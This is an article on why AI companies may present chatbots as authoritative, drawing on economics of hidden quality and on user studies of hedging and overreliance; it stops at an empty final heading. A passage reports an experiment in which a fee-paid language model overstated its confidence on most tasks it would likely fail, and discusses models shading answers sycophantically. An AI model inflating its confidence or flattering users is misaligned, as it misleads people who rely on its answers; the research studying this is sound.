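# Commercial incentives to present language models as authoritative oracles

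## What it means to present a language model as an authority

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. OpenAI sells access to its models through the chatbot ChatGPT, Anthropic through Claude, and Google through Gemini. People ask these chatbots about illness, law, news, homework and computer code. The companies promote them as sources of expert answers but also warn, often in small print, that the answers may be wrong. Critics argue that the companies make the promotion more prominent than the warning because it earns them more money. These critics object to authoritative presentation, meaning wording, design or advertising that encourages users to take an answer as settled.

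*Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and got three different dates, all wrong. Someone who asked once would have seen a single date, which looks the same whether or not it comes from a reliable record. Longer answers can hide the problem better. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarise a research article. According to the summary, the article proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth caught the error only because of having co-written the article, a study of poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups. The article did not examine memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it.

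### How a model produces an answer

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the tokens that actually came next a higher probability. The finished model also answers questions by predicting tokens. It computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. Later training stages turn this text predictor into an assistant. One of them, preference training, adjusts the model towards answers that people like.

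Pretraining does not label sentences as true or false. This hardly matters for much of language, since spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns and errors in them disappear as models grow, but isolated facts don't follow such patterns. OpenAI illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. Given enough labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph. When a model has too little information about a rare fact, the most likely continuation still has the form of a correct answer, with a date where a date belongs. The result is a hallucination, a false or invented statement that the model presents as true. OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can also answer "I don't know".

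### Confidence and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches that share. Suppose a system states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 70 are correct. Its accuracy is 70%. Good calibration would have required 90 correct answers, so the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A system can close that gap without becoming more accurate by stating 70% confidence in every answer. Its stated confidence would then match its accuracy on average, but a user with one particular answer would learn only that it is as doubtful as all the others. Another system might state 98% for fifty of its answers and 42% for the other fifty, and get 49 and 21 of them right. It would also get 70 right in total and be perfectly calibrated, but its user would know which half to check. Users need a system that can separate good answers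 from bad ones, and neither an accuracy score nor an average of stated confidence shows whether a product can do this.

Chatbots rarely give percentages unprompted, so they usually express confidence in words. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks an answer as uncertain, though which words qualify is partly a matter of convention. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. By that fairly strict count, about three quarters of wrong answers from the five freely downloadable models they tested had no hedge. They ran those models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the figure is weak evidence about the leading commercial products.

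OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much abstention, or declining to answer, matters. Of two models from 2025, the older, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was two points more accurate over all the questions, but when it gave an answer, it was right only about a quarter of the time, compared with nearly half for the newer model.

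Asking a chatbot how sure it is does not establish whether its answer is reliable, because the reply is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. The paper argues for a rival type of model, which is a reason to treat its criticism with caution, but experiments have found large gaps between chatbots' stated confidence and their accuracy. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports on a Carnegie Mellon University study in which people and chatbots identified hand-drawn sketches and estimated their own scores. Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in 20 on average, but it estimated its score at about 10 before the task and 14.4 afterward. The study tested models from several years ago on an unusual task.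 Danny Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, said that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web and returned a perfect answer with perfectly calibrated confidence.

Models have improved a great deal since. The strongest systems of late 2026 solve research problems that specialists had left open, and on many everyday questions they are more dependable than the people asking. They still give some wrong answers in the same tone as right ones. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that multiple models had returned misinformation when it asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it published articles about them. Full Fact chose questions on which falsehoods were already spreading, so its findings are not a general error rate. Progress arguably makes the remaining errors harder to catch,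 because a user who has had fifty good answers in a row has little reason to check the next one.

### Where the authority comes from

The most obvious source of an answer's apparent authority is its wording. Illingworth observes that the false summary had the confident tone of an abstract, and that a figure such as 27% makes a sentence seem fact-checked. In Bittel's report, Oppenheimer says that people learn from birth to read doubt in cues such as a furrowed brow or a slow reply, and that a chatbot offers few of them.

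The interface can also make a model seem authoritative. A traditional search engine lists competing pages for the user to choose between, while a chatbot typically gives one answer in which reliable and doubtful sentences look the same. Designers could mark the doubtful sentences or put a source next to each claim. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School and a vice president at the software marketplace G2, says that chatbots could show how confident the model is in a response, but that their makers have no real incentive to add this.

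Advertising reaches people before they have asked a model anything. It includes product pages, launch events and executives' interviews as well as paid commercials, and it has more than one audience. When OpenAI pitches ChatGPT to companies that might buy advertising space in it, it describes the product under the heading "Where decisions take shape" and gives examples such as choosing business software, planning a renovation or looking for a job. OpenAI is claiming that ChatGPT influences decisions. It doesn't promise accuracy there, though a product that people use to make decisions should be accurate.

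These sources of authority may not match. A company may advertise a product as an expert even though the model's answers are carefully hedged, or advertise it modestly even though the answers read like an encyclopedia. Evidence about one source is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### How the companies earn money

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, advertising, and usage fees, which software developers pay based on how much their programs use the model. Companies also raise money from investors, in some cases a great deal.

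OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In an interview reported in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that businesses and consumers each supplied about half. Business revenue had doubled in three months while consumer revenue had grown by 20%, which implies that consumers supplied a little over 60% of the total in the previous quarter. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay for it.

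OpenAI's advertising revenue is growing fast from a small base. The company put it at $1 billion a year at the end of August. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Friar put it at $3 billion by early December, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. These annualized figures extrapolate a short period's revenue to a full year, and the latest follows Cyber Monday, a peak day for online shopping. OpenAI's annualized revenue from all sources was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Advertising therefore brings in about 4% to 6% of the total, so an argument that chatbots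 flatter or impress users mainly to show them advertisements currently concerns a minor source of income.

Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was $16.96 billion, by 孙's account, but its stock market filing sets out no advertising business, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says roughly 80% of revenue comes from business customers and calls it repeatable "but not necessarily contractual". Anthropic annualizes its income by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscription income by 12, then adding the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews description quoted by Willison (2026). The analyst's qualification matters because customers who pay by use can cut their spending within weeks if the product disappoints them. Buyers of programming tools can often tell when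 a product is bad because faulty code tends to fail when someone runs it, a test that consumers asking about a rash or a lease don't have.

Investors have paid for much of the industry's growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as showing $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. Its stock market listing in November raised another $81 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. OpenAI depends more on investors. According to 孙, it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and its revenue covered slightly less than half of its costs. Forlini describes it as struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Investors are therefore another audience for claims about what the models can do. According to Axios, companies that need money for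 the next model have to keep making bigger promises, and talk of unreliability makes that harder.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The criticism that commercial incentives make chatbots sound overconfident combines several claims, and readers can easily mistake proof of one for proof of all of them.

One claim is that companies present their systems as more reliable than they are. Testing it requires measuring both how reliable the wording, interface or advertising makes a system seem to users and how accurate the answers they get are. A list of errors doesn't show what users were led to expect, and a boastful advertisement may be true. The claim would fail if hedges appeared mostly in wrong answers, advertised success rates held up in ordinary use, and users trusted wrong answers noticeably less than right ones.

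The claim also requires that the companies know customers underestimate their products' mistakes. Some of the evidence is public. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that "ChatGPT also hallucinates", and that GPT-5 did so significantly less often but had not stopped. This shows that OpenAI knew about the mistakes, not that it knew customers underestimated them, and by publishing them the company was at least partly disclosing them. Stronger evidence would be internal research on how users read answers and warnings, or complaints that managers saw and set aside. Records showing that a company had tested its warnings and had good grounds to think users understood them would count against the claim.

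The hardest claim to establish is that commercial gain is a cause of models' confident errors. Sanders told Axios, "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." That is the opinion of one informed observer, who also thinks people should use generative AI twice as much as they do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) instead traces the errors to training and evaluation procedures that reward guessing, much as exams reward students who never leave a blank. A university laboratory with nothing to sell could follow the same procedures and get the same errors, in which case commerce would explain less than critics suppose.

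Cases in which a company gave up some advantage to be candid would also weaken the causal claim. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank expressing uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong, and gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors than its predecessor while scoring slightly lower on accuracy, the measure most leaderboards use to rank models. But this comparison covers one small model on one test, and it does not show whether OpenAI lost any customers because the model abstained more often.

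Commercial incentives can lead a company to present a language model as an authority without anyone deciding to mislead. A company that tests two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one users return to more often will drift towards confident answers if users prefer them, even if nobody at the company discusses confidence. It will drift the other way if users prefer a frank "I don't know".

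## Economic theory: when a seller gains by overstating reliability

If a company keeps whichever version of its chatbot brings users back, the result depends on what those users can find out about the answers. Economists have studied the same problem in used cars, hotels and financial advice, and they sort products by when the buyer learns how good they are. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, classes clothes as search goods, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine as an experience good, which the buyer judges by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, because even if the car runs perfectly afterwards, the owner doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

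A chatbot is a different kind of good for different questions. A user can judge a limerick by reading it and a recipe by cooking it, but may never learn whether a chatbot was right that a mole is harmless or that a contract clause is unenforceable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe how customers of experts worry about paying for a service the expert did not provide and about receiving treatment they did not need. An answer that looks well researched but involved no research resembles the first problem. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) extends the idea to billing, since customers who pay by the amount of text a model processes cannot easily verify that amount.

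### Hidden quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that hidden quality can destroy a market even when buyers know that some of the goods are bad. In one example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much. A sale could therefore benefit both, but buyers can't see a car's quality. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay 1. Cutting the price makes the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, which lowers the average again. At any price *p*, average quality is *p*/2 and the average car is worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so nobody buys.

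A company that pays for extra checking behind each answer is like someone selling a good car in Akerlof's used-car market. If users cannot tell a checked answer from an unchecked one, the company can't charge more for it, and a rival that skips the checking has lower costs. Akerlof adds that when buyers judge quality by an average, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group rather than to the one that provided it.

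The lemons argument applies to qualities that buyers can't see, such as whether the confidence of an answer is justified. It fits the AI market as a whole badly. Buyers can see much of a model's quality for themselves, so companies compete by releasing better models.

People do not always respond to hidden quality by refusing to buy. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built an experimental market in which participants could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Participants who had no information about quality used AI too little when few of the systems were bad and too much when many were, and they learned only slightly from experience. In a market with many unreliable products, overreliance may therefore be a more realistic danger than the market collapse Akerlof described.

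Chatbot users also face a difficulty that car buyers don't, because the same product can be excellent on one question and wrong on a similar one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing the bridge spend 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span they stand on is 6.8 metres. In the same way, an average test score can understate the errors that users meet. This assumes that questions are spread evenly. Real questions may cluster on popular topics that models know well, which would have the opposite effect.

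Gans also identifies a commercial reason for candour. Some cautious customers would refuse to use a model without knowing where it is unreliable, but might use it if the company showed them. This incentive weakens as models improve, because once a model is good enough to use without that information, the information adds less value and the company has less to gain by providing it.

### Hidden attributes

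Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why a company may not tell customers what a boastful rival leaves out, even when doing so could seem to win them over. In their hypothetical example, a Hilton hotel room costs $100 to supply. Hilton advertises it at $80 and makes up the difference on parking, telephone calls and other extras that guests forget to consider when they book. A competitor called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras, and warns the public about Hilton.

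A guest who takes the warning seriously can still book the $80 room, bring a mobile phone and travel by taxi. If the guest counts the inconvenience as a $10 loss, the stay comes to $90 and Hilton remains the better deal. Transparent's campaign therefore hurts Hilton and helps Hilton's guests, but it brings Transparent no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, because educating customers makes them less profitable without making them switch.

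Suppose a cautious AI company advertises the errors in a bolder rival's answers. Users who believe the advertisement may keep using the rival's chatbot, which answers everything, and check the important answers themselves. The cautious company would then have paid to inform its rival's customers without winning them over.

The comparison is imperfect. Hilton collects the money that careless guests spend on extras, whereas an AI company collects nothing when someone acts on a wrong answer. It gains indirectly, through lower costs and a product that appears to do more. AI companies also warn users that answers may be wrong, so they don't hide the risk of error completely. But a general warning doesn't tell users how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. Similarly, printer buyers all know that ink costs money, yet in a survey cited by Gabaix and Laibson, only 3% of printer owners claimed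 to have known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Hidden quality explains why a seller might keep quiet about errors, but not why sounding certain would attract customers. Economists and psychologists explain that appeal with the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) report three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also tended to think the overconfident adviser knew more and, in the experiment that measured this, had been right more often.

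Suppose one adviser gives a stock a 65% chance of rising and another gives it 95%. If it rises, both picked the right direction, but the bolder one looks more impressive. Only someone who kept a record over many stocks would discover that the 95% predictions came true far less than 95% of the time. The heuristic of trusting the more confident speaker is reasonable in many settings, because among honest people who know their own limits, the confident ones usually know more. It fails when sounding certain is as easy as hedging, as it is for a language model.

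Competition may not stop sellers from overstating their reliability. In Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), people sold advice to one another. Overconfidence helped them sell, and competition between advisers made them more overconfident. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports that people fall back on the confidence heuristic when feedback about an adviser's accuracy is unavailable or costly, as it is for users of a credence good. These experiments all used human or fictional advisers, so they suggest a mechanism to look for in chatbots but don't establish how strong it is there.

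### Two products compared

An example with invented numbers shows how much a product's perceived value depends on whether users notice its errors. Product A answers all 100 questions and gets 85 right. Product B answers 80 of them, gets 76 right, and abstains on the other 20. A right answer or an unnoticed error feels worth 1 point to the user. A noticed error subtracts 2 points, and an abstention subtracts 0.5.

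If users notice 10% of errors, then on average 13.5 of A's 15 errors pass as right answers and 1.5 annoy users. A's score is 85 + 13.5 − 3, or 95.5. B has only four errors, but it loses 10 points for its abstentions and scores 76 + 3.6 − 0.8 − 10, or 68.8. In general, if users notice a share *d* of errors, A scores 100 − 45*d* and B scores 70 − 12*d*.

| Share of errors that users notice | Product A | Product B |
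|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.5 | 68.8 |
| 50% | 77.5 | 64.0 |
| 91% | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| 100% | 55.0 | 58.0 |

B overtakes A only when users notice about 91% of errors, so a company guided by ratings or return visits would almost always choose A. Yet if an unnoticed error does as much harm as a noticed one, B serves users better, by 58 points to 55, no matter how many errors they notice.

If both products run on the same model, A gets nine right and 11 wrong on the 20 questions that B declines to answer. B's users avoid the 11 wrong answers but lose the nine right ones. A third design could answer those 20 questions with a clear hedge, which might preserve the value of the nine right answers. Its score would depend on whether users found a hedged answer more satisfying than a refusal.

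The result is sensitive to the penalty for a noticed error. If the penalty rises from 2 points to 10, with everything else unchanged, B wins once users notice about 25% of errors. A law firm or a hospital may well be in this position, unlike someone settling an argument over dinner, because a single bad answer can be very expensive and the staff have the training to spot one.

In a 2025 essay for The Conversation, Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued that users would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer, and that measuring uncertainty takes extra computation, which makes each answer more expensive. In the example, if the penalty for an abstention is more than 0.65 points, A wins even when users notice every error. With no penalty, users would still have to notice about 61% of errors before B came out ahead, because A gets credit for wrong answers that pass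 as right.

Xing's argument about computation is strongest for free services, where a company pays for every additional calculation and collects no fee for the answer. The argument about users is a prediction of how people would behave, and it is too simple if it assumes that a chatbot must either guess or refuse, because a chatbot can also look up the answer, ask for more details or answer only the part it can support. Better models also need to abstain less often.

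### Reputation and checking

The example leaves out future revenue, which a company may lose if a user catches a serious error and cancels a subscription. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) presents an economic model of this risk, in which sellers buy answers from model developers, resell them, and decide how much to spend on checking. A user who receives a hallucination leaves for good. Sellers with no prospect of repeat business do no checking, but those who value future fees enough will pay for it. They check more as the share of users with a lot at stake rises. In a numerical example, sellers choose between a cheap language model that hallucinates 20% of the time before checking and a more expensive one that does so 13% of the time. They switch to the more expensive one when high-stakes users make up a little over a quarter of the market.

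This is good news for buyers of legal and medical services, but it relies heavily on the model's assumption that users always notice a hallucination. If they noticed only one in ten, the nine they missed would do the seller much less harm.

Business customers come closest to meeting the assumption, because they can try a product on cases whose answers they already know. Suppliers do market reliability to them. Axios reported in 2025 that Amazon Web Services advertised a filter for business customers and said it catches more than 75% of hallucinated responses. OpenAI's guide for developers discussed how much accuracy is enough for a working product. Consumers benefit too if companies use the same models for both groups, but a company can still make the consumer version sound more confident.

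A good reputation can also make exaggeration safer. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that earns a fee for each task a user delegates to it, even if it fails. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. The user then delegates the task or does it herself, and she learns how the agent performs only if she delegates. Complete honesty cannot last under these rules, because if users believed every report, they would blame bad luck when a confident agent failed, and the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

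In this model, an agent whose reputation is strong enough to survive a failure reports high confidence on every hard task. An agent with a more fragile reputation has to weigh its current fee against future ones, and if it is patient, it exaggerates only some of the time. By this reasoning, a trusted brand can overstate its reliability at less risk than a newcomer that customers doubt. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* raises the opposite concern, that the market increasingly consists of small providers with less reputation to lose. Both can be true, because a famous company has more to lose from a scandal but can more easily survive an ordinary mistake.

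Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They also gave it mathematics questions on which it had to estimate its own chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when they simply asked how confident it was, and by 19.2 points in the game. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the difference between its average confidence on each fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. The researchers supplied the incentive themselves, so the experiment shows that a model can respond to a fee, not that companies train their models to do so.

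Users who know about a bias can sometimes correct for it. In a simple model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who know how far an assistant leans towards their own views discount its advice correctly on average, while people who underestimate the bias do not. Discounting works less well against inflated confidence, because a user who lowers every confidence figure still can't tell which answers to check. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, with the exaggeration they measured, a trusting user would lose 68% of the benefit of handing over tasks, and a user who understood exactly how the agent exaggerated would still suffer 71% of that loss. The calculation uses idealised users, but it is a reason to doubt that teaching users to be sceptical would be enough.

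Checking answers does not guarantee honesty either. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, study a company that wants its model to look as reliable on the user's topic as on the tasks in its advertisements. Suppose a user expects a renovation to cost $10,000 and the model's best estimate is $14,000. A better-informed model would rely less on the user's expectation and depart further from it. A weaker model can imitate this by answering $16,000 instead of $14,000. Cheng and Reshidi prove that the company gains from this kind of exaggeration when users check all answers equally often, even if they check every one, though more checking reduces the exaggeration.

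Real users probably check the answers that surprise them. If they do this enough, the company's best policy is to be sycophantic on some answers, moving them towards what the user already believes, perhaps to $12,000. Truthful reporting is never the best policy in this model, whatever users check. However, the distortion affects what the answer says, not how certain it sounds. The proof also makes the strong assumptions that the company knows how weak its language model is on the topic and that users know the company's reporting policy.

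### Guarantees, liability and voluntary disclosure

Akerlof's remedies for hidden quality include guarantees, which move the risk of a bad product from the buyer to the seller. A company that compensated users for wrong answers would bear the cost of overstating its model's reliability. But someone would have to establish that an answer was wrong, which the buyer of a credence good struggles to do, and then work out how much of the loss came from the answer and how much from what the user did with it. Legal liability has the same difficulty, and is most likely to work for errors that cause losses large enough for somebody to investigate.

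Liability can also discourage candour. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which compares how much AI developers reveal about their models, notes that companies often publish capability tests because good results help sell the product, while reports of risks could expose them to lawsuits. A company facing the threat of liability might therefore make its product safer, say less about its faults, or both.

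The most optimistic theory, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed separately in 1981, holds that good sellers will disclose their quality voluntarily. Suppose four companies sell chatbots that are right 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% of the time, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers assume the average, 80%, for any company that stays silent, so the best company gains by publishing its figure. The average of the other three is then 75%, so the company at 85% publishes too. That leaves an average of 70%, so the company at 75% also publishes. Buyers can now infer that the one silent company is the worst. Lecture notes from MIT describe this full disclosure principle as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle, because Akerlof's good sellers leave the market when they can't prove their quality, and here they can.

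The chain of disclosures requires figures that buyers can trust, a low cost of publishing them, and buyers who assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing. Gabaix and Laibson show that it can break down when enough buyers never think about the missing information. Erlei and colleagues add that sellers in practice disclose selectively, make bad news hard to find, or make it complicated. AI companies can easily do this because no single figure measures a chatbot's accuracy. A company can publish an excellent mathematics score and leave out how often its model is wrong about tenancy law, and few tenants will notice.

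Disclosure is lopsided in the way this would predict. Only four of the 13 companies in the transparency index tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. The index doesn't establish why the other nine didn't do both, and its count covers risks in general, so it is only indirect evidence about how openly companies report wrong answers.

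## Experiments on users: how stated confidence affects trust and choice

The comparison of Products A and B relied on invented figures for how often users notice errors and how much they dislike abstentions. Researchers have studied both questions by showing people real and made-up chatbot answers. Their experiments measure three outcomes. Trust is how reliable a person believes an answer or a system to be. Correct reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Product choice is which system a person uses, pays for or returns to. A hedge can make people trust an answer less but rely on the system more correctly, and neither effect shows whether they will switch to a rival's chatbot. The argument that confident chatbots earn more money depends on product choice, which researchers have studied least.

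### Answers with and without hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, came close to measuring all three. They asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and lightly edited them, and four of the eight were wrong. One group saw no hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, opened with a hedge, which was personal ("I'm not sure, but...") for one group and impersonal ("It's not clear, but...") for the other. A fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the web.

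| | No hedges | Personal hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Agreement with the system's answers | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Participants' own accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Desire to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with no hedges, personal hedges made people trust the answers less, get more questions right and want the system less. These differences were all statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. None of the differences between impersonal hedges and no hedges was statistically significant.

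On the four questions the system got wrong, its unhedged answers made people less accurate. Those who saw them were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had no AI. Only 19% of the answers in the unhedged group drew on the participant's own web search, compared with 93% in the group without AI.

The hedges were placed at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong, but they still made people more careful. In the group with personal hedges, a hedge on a wrong answer raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. If those effects held elsewhere, random hedging would improve accuracy only when more than about 26% of a system's answers were wrong. This threshold is rough because the estimates come from an exploratory analysis, but leading chatbots' error rates on most everyday questions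 are now well below it. To be useful, their hedges would have to appear mainly on wrong answers.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a test of hedges in a task that people did with an AI system. When the researchers hedged exactly the turns where the system was wrong, people accepted 34% of those turns instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the model placed the hedges, only 69% of them fell on errors. People accepted 41% of those errors instead of 57%, but their acceptance of the correct turns that the model had hedged also fell, from 87% to 49%. They accepted slightly more of the errors it had not hedged, 62% instead of 56%. The differences for the model's own hedges were not statistically significant, though they are what one would expect if people take the absence of a hedge as a good sign.

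### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can judge the accuracy of answers that contain no deliberate hedges. They recruited 301 people for two sets of experiments with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which ordinary users don't see.

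When participants read the models' standard explanations, they gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities ranked such pairs correctly 75% to 78% of the time. The internal probabilities therefore contained usable information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

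Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The size of that overestimate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right.

In the second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the hedges and the length of the explanations. People thought an answer was less likely to be correct when its explanation began "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A company could make a chatbot seem more reliable by making its answers longer.

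The researchers then kept only the judgments in which the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Kim's participants could look things up, which may be why hedges improved their accuracy.

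*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, examined how lay people judge medical advice, whose quality most readers cannot judge even after following it. The researchers took patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and generated other answers to the questions with GPT-3, a model from 2020. Four physicians graded the model's answers, which the researchers then sorted into high and low accuracy. Next, 96 people rated a mixture of answers without knowing their source. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, the high-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.26, the low-accuracy ones 4.06 and the doctors' answers 3.85. The difference between the low-accuracy answers and the doctors' was not statistically significant. Participants judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors'.

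This is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it looks. The low-accuracy group included answers that three of the four physicians had marked "maybe", so some may have been incomplete or doubtful rather than false. The doctors' answers were brief forum posts, some with spelling mistakes, and participants found them harder to understand. Six other physicians who rated the answers without knowing their source found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors and GPT-3. The experiment suggests that lay readers trust clear prose, but it did not vary how confident the answers sounded.

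A more recent study is somewhat more encouraging. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States true and false answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to the same general questions. People rated the true answers about 0.8 points more accurate on a five-point scale, so they could partly tell them apart. But the researchers had instructed the models to write the false answers, which may be easier or harder to spot than errors that models make unprompted.

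### Confident wording without an answer

In most of these experiments, people could judge the content of an answer as well as its tone. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed participants a hard geography question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants then chose between relying on the AI and looking up the answer. The researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who did half of the task in English.

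People relied on strongly confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly confident English answers and 15% of its Japanese ones. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the two rates to estimate how often a user would rely on a confident answer that was wrong, and got 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, but participants gave those hedges less weight than English ones. A company that tests its hedges only in English could therefore misjudge how well they work in other languages.

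Participants saw no answers, so the experiment did not measure how often they would accept a wrong one. The estimates come from multiplying rates, which assumes that people would rely on a confident opening just as often when the rest of the sentence was wrong. A reader who saw the whole reply might notice, for example, that it named a city in the wrong country.

The exact phrase a model uses to express confidence makes a large difference to how much people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier study in English, reliance was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". Rathi and colleagues point out that models rarely express confidence unless asked to, and that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. A chatbot may therefore gain people's trust just by leaving out hedges.

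A system's certainty can also affect how confident people are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about 0.25 points more confident on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether its advice was right made a difference of about 0.14 points. Both effects are small, but ideally correctness would matter more than the AI's certainty.

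### Users' confidence in themselves

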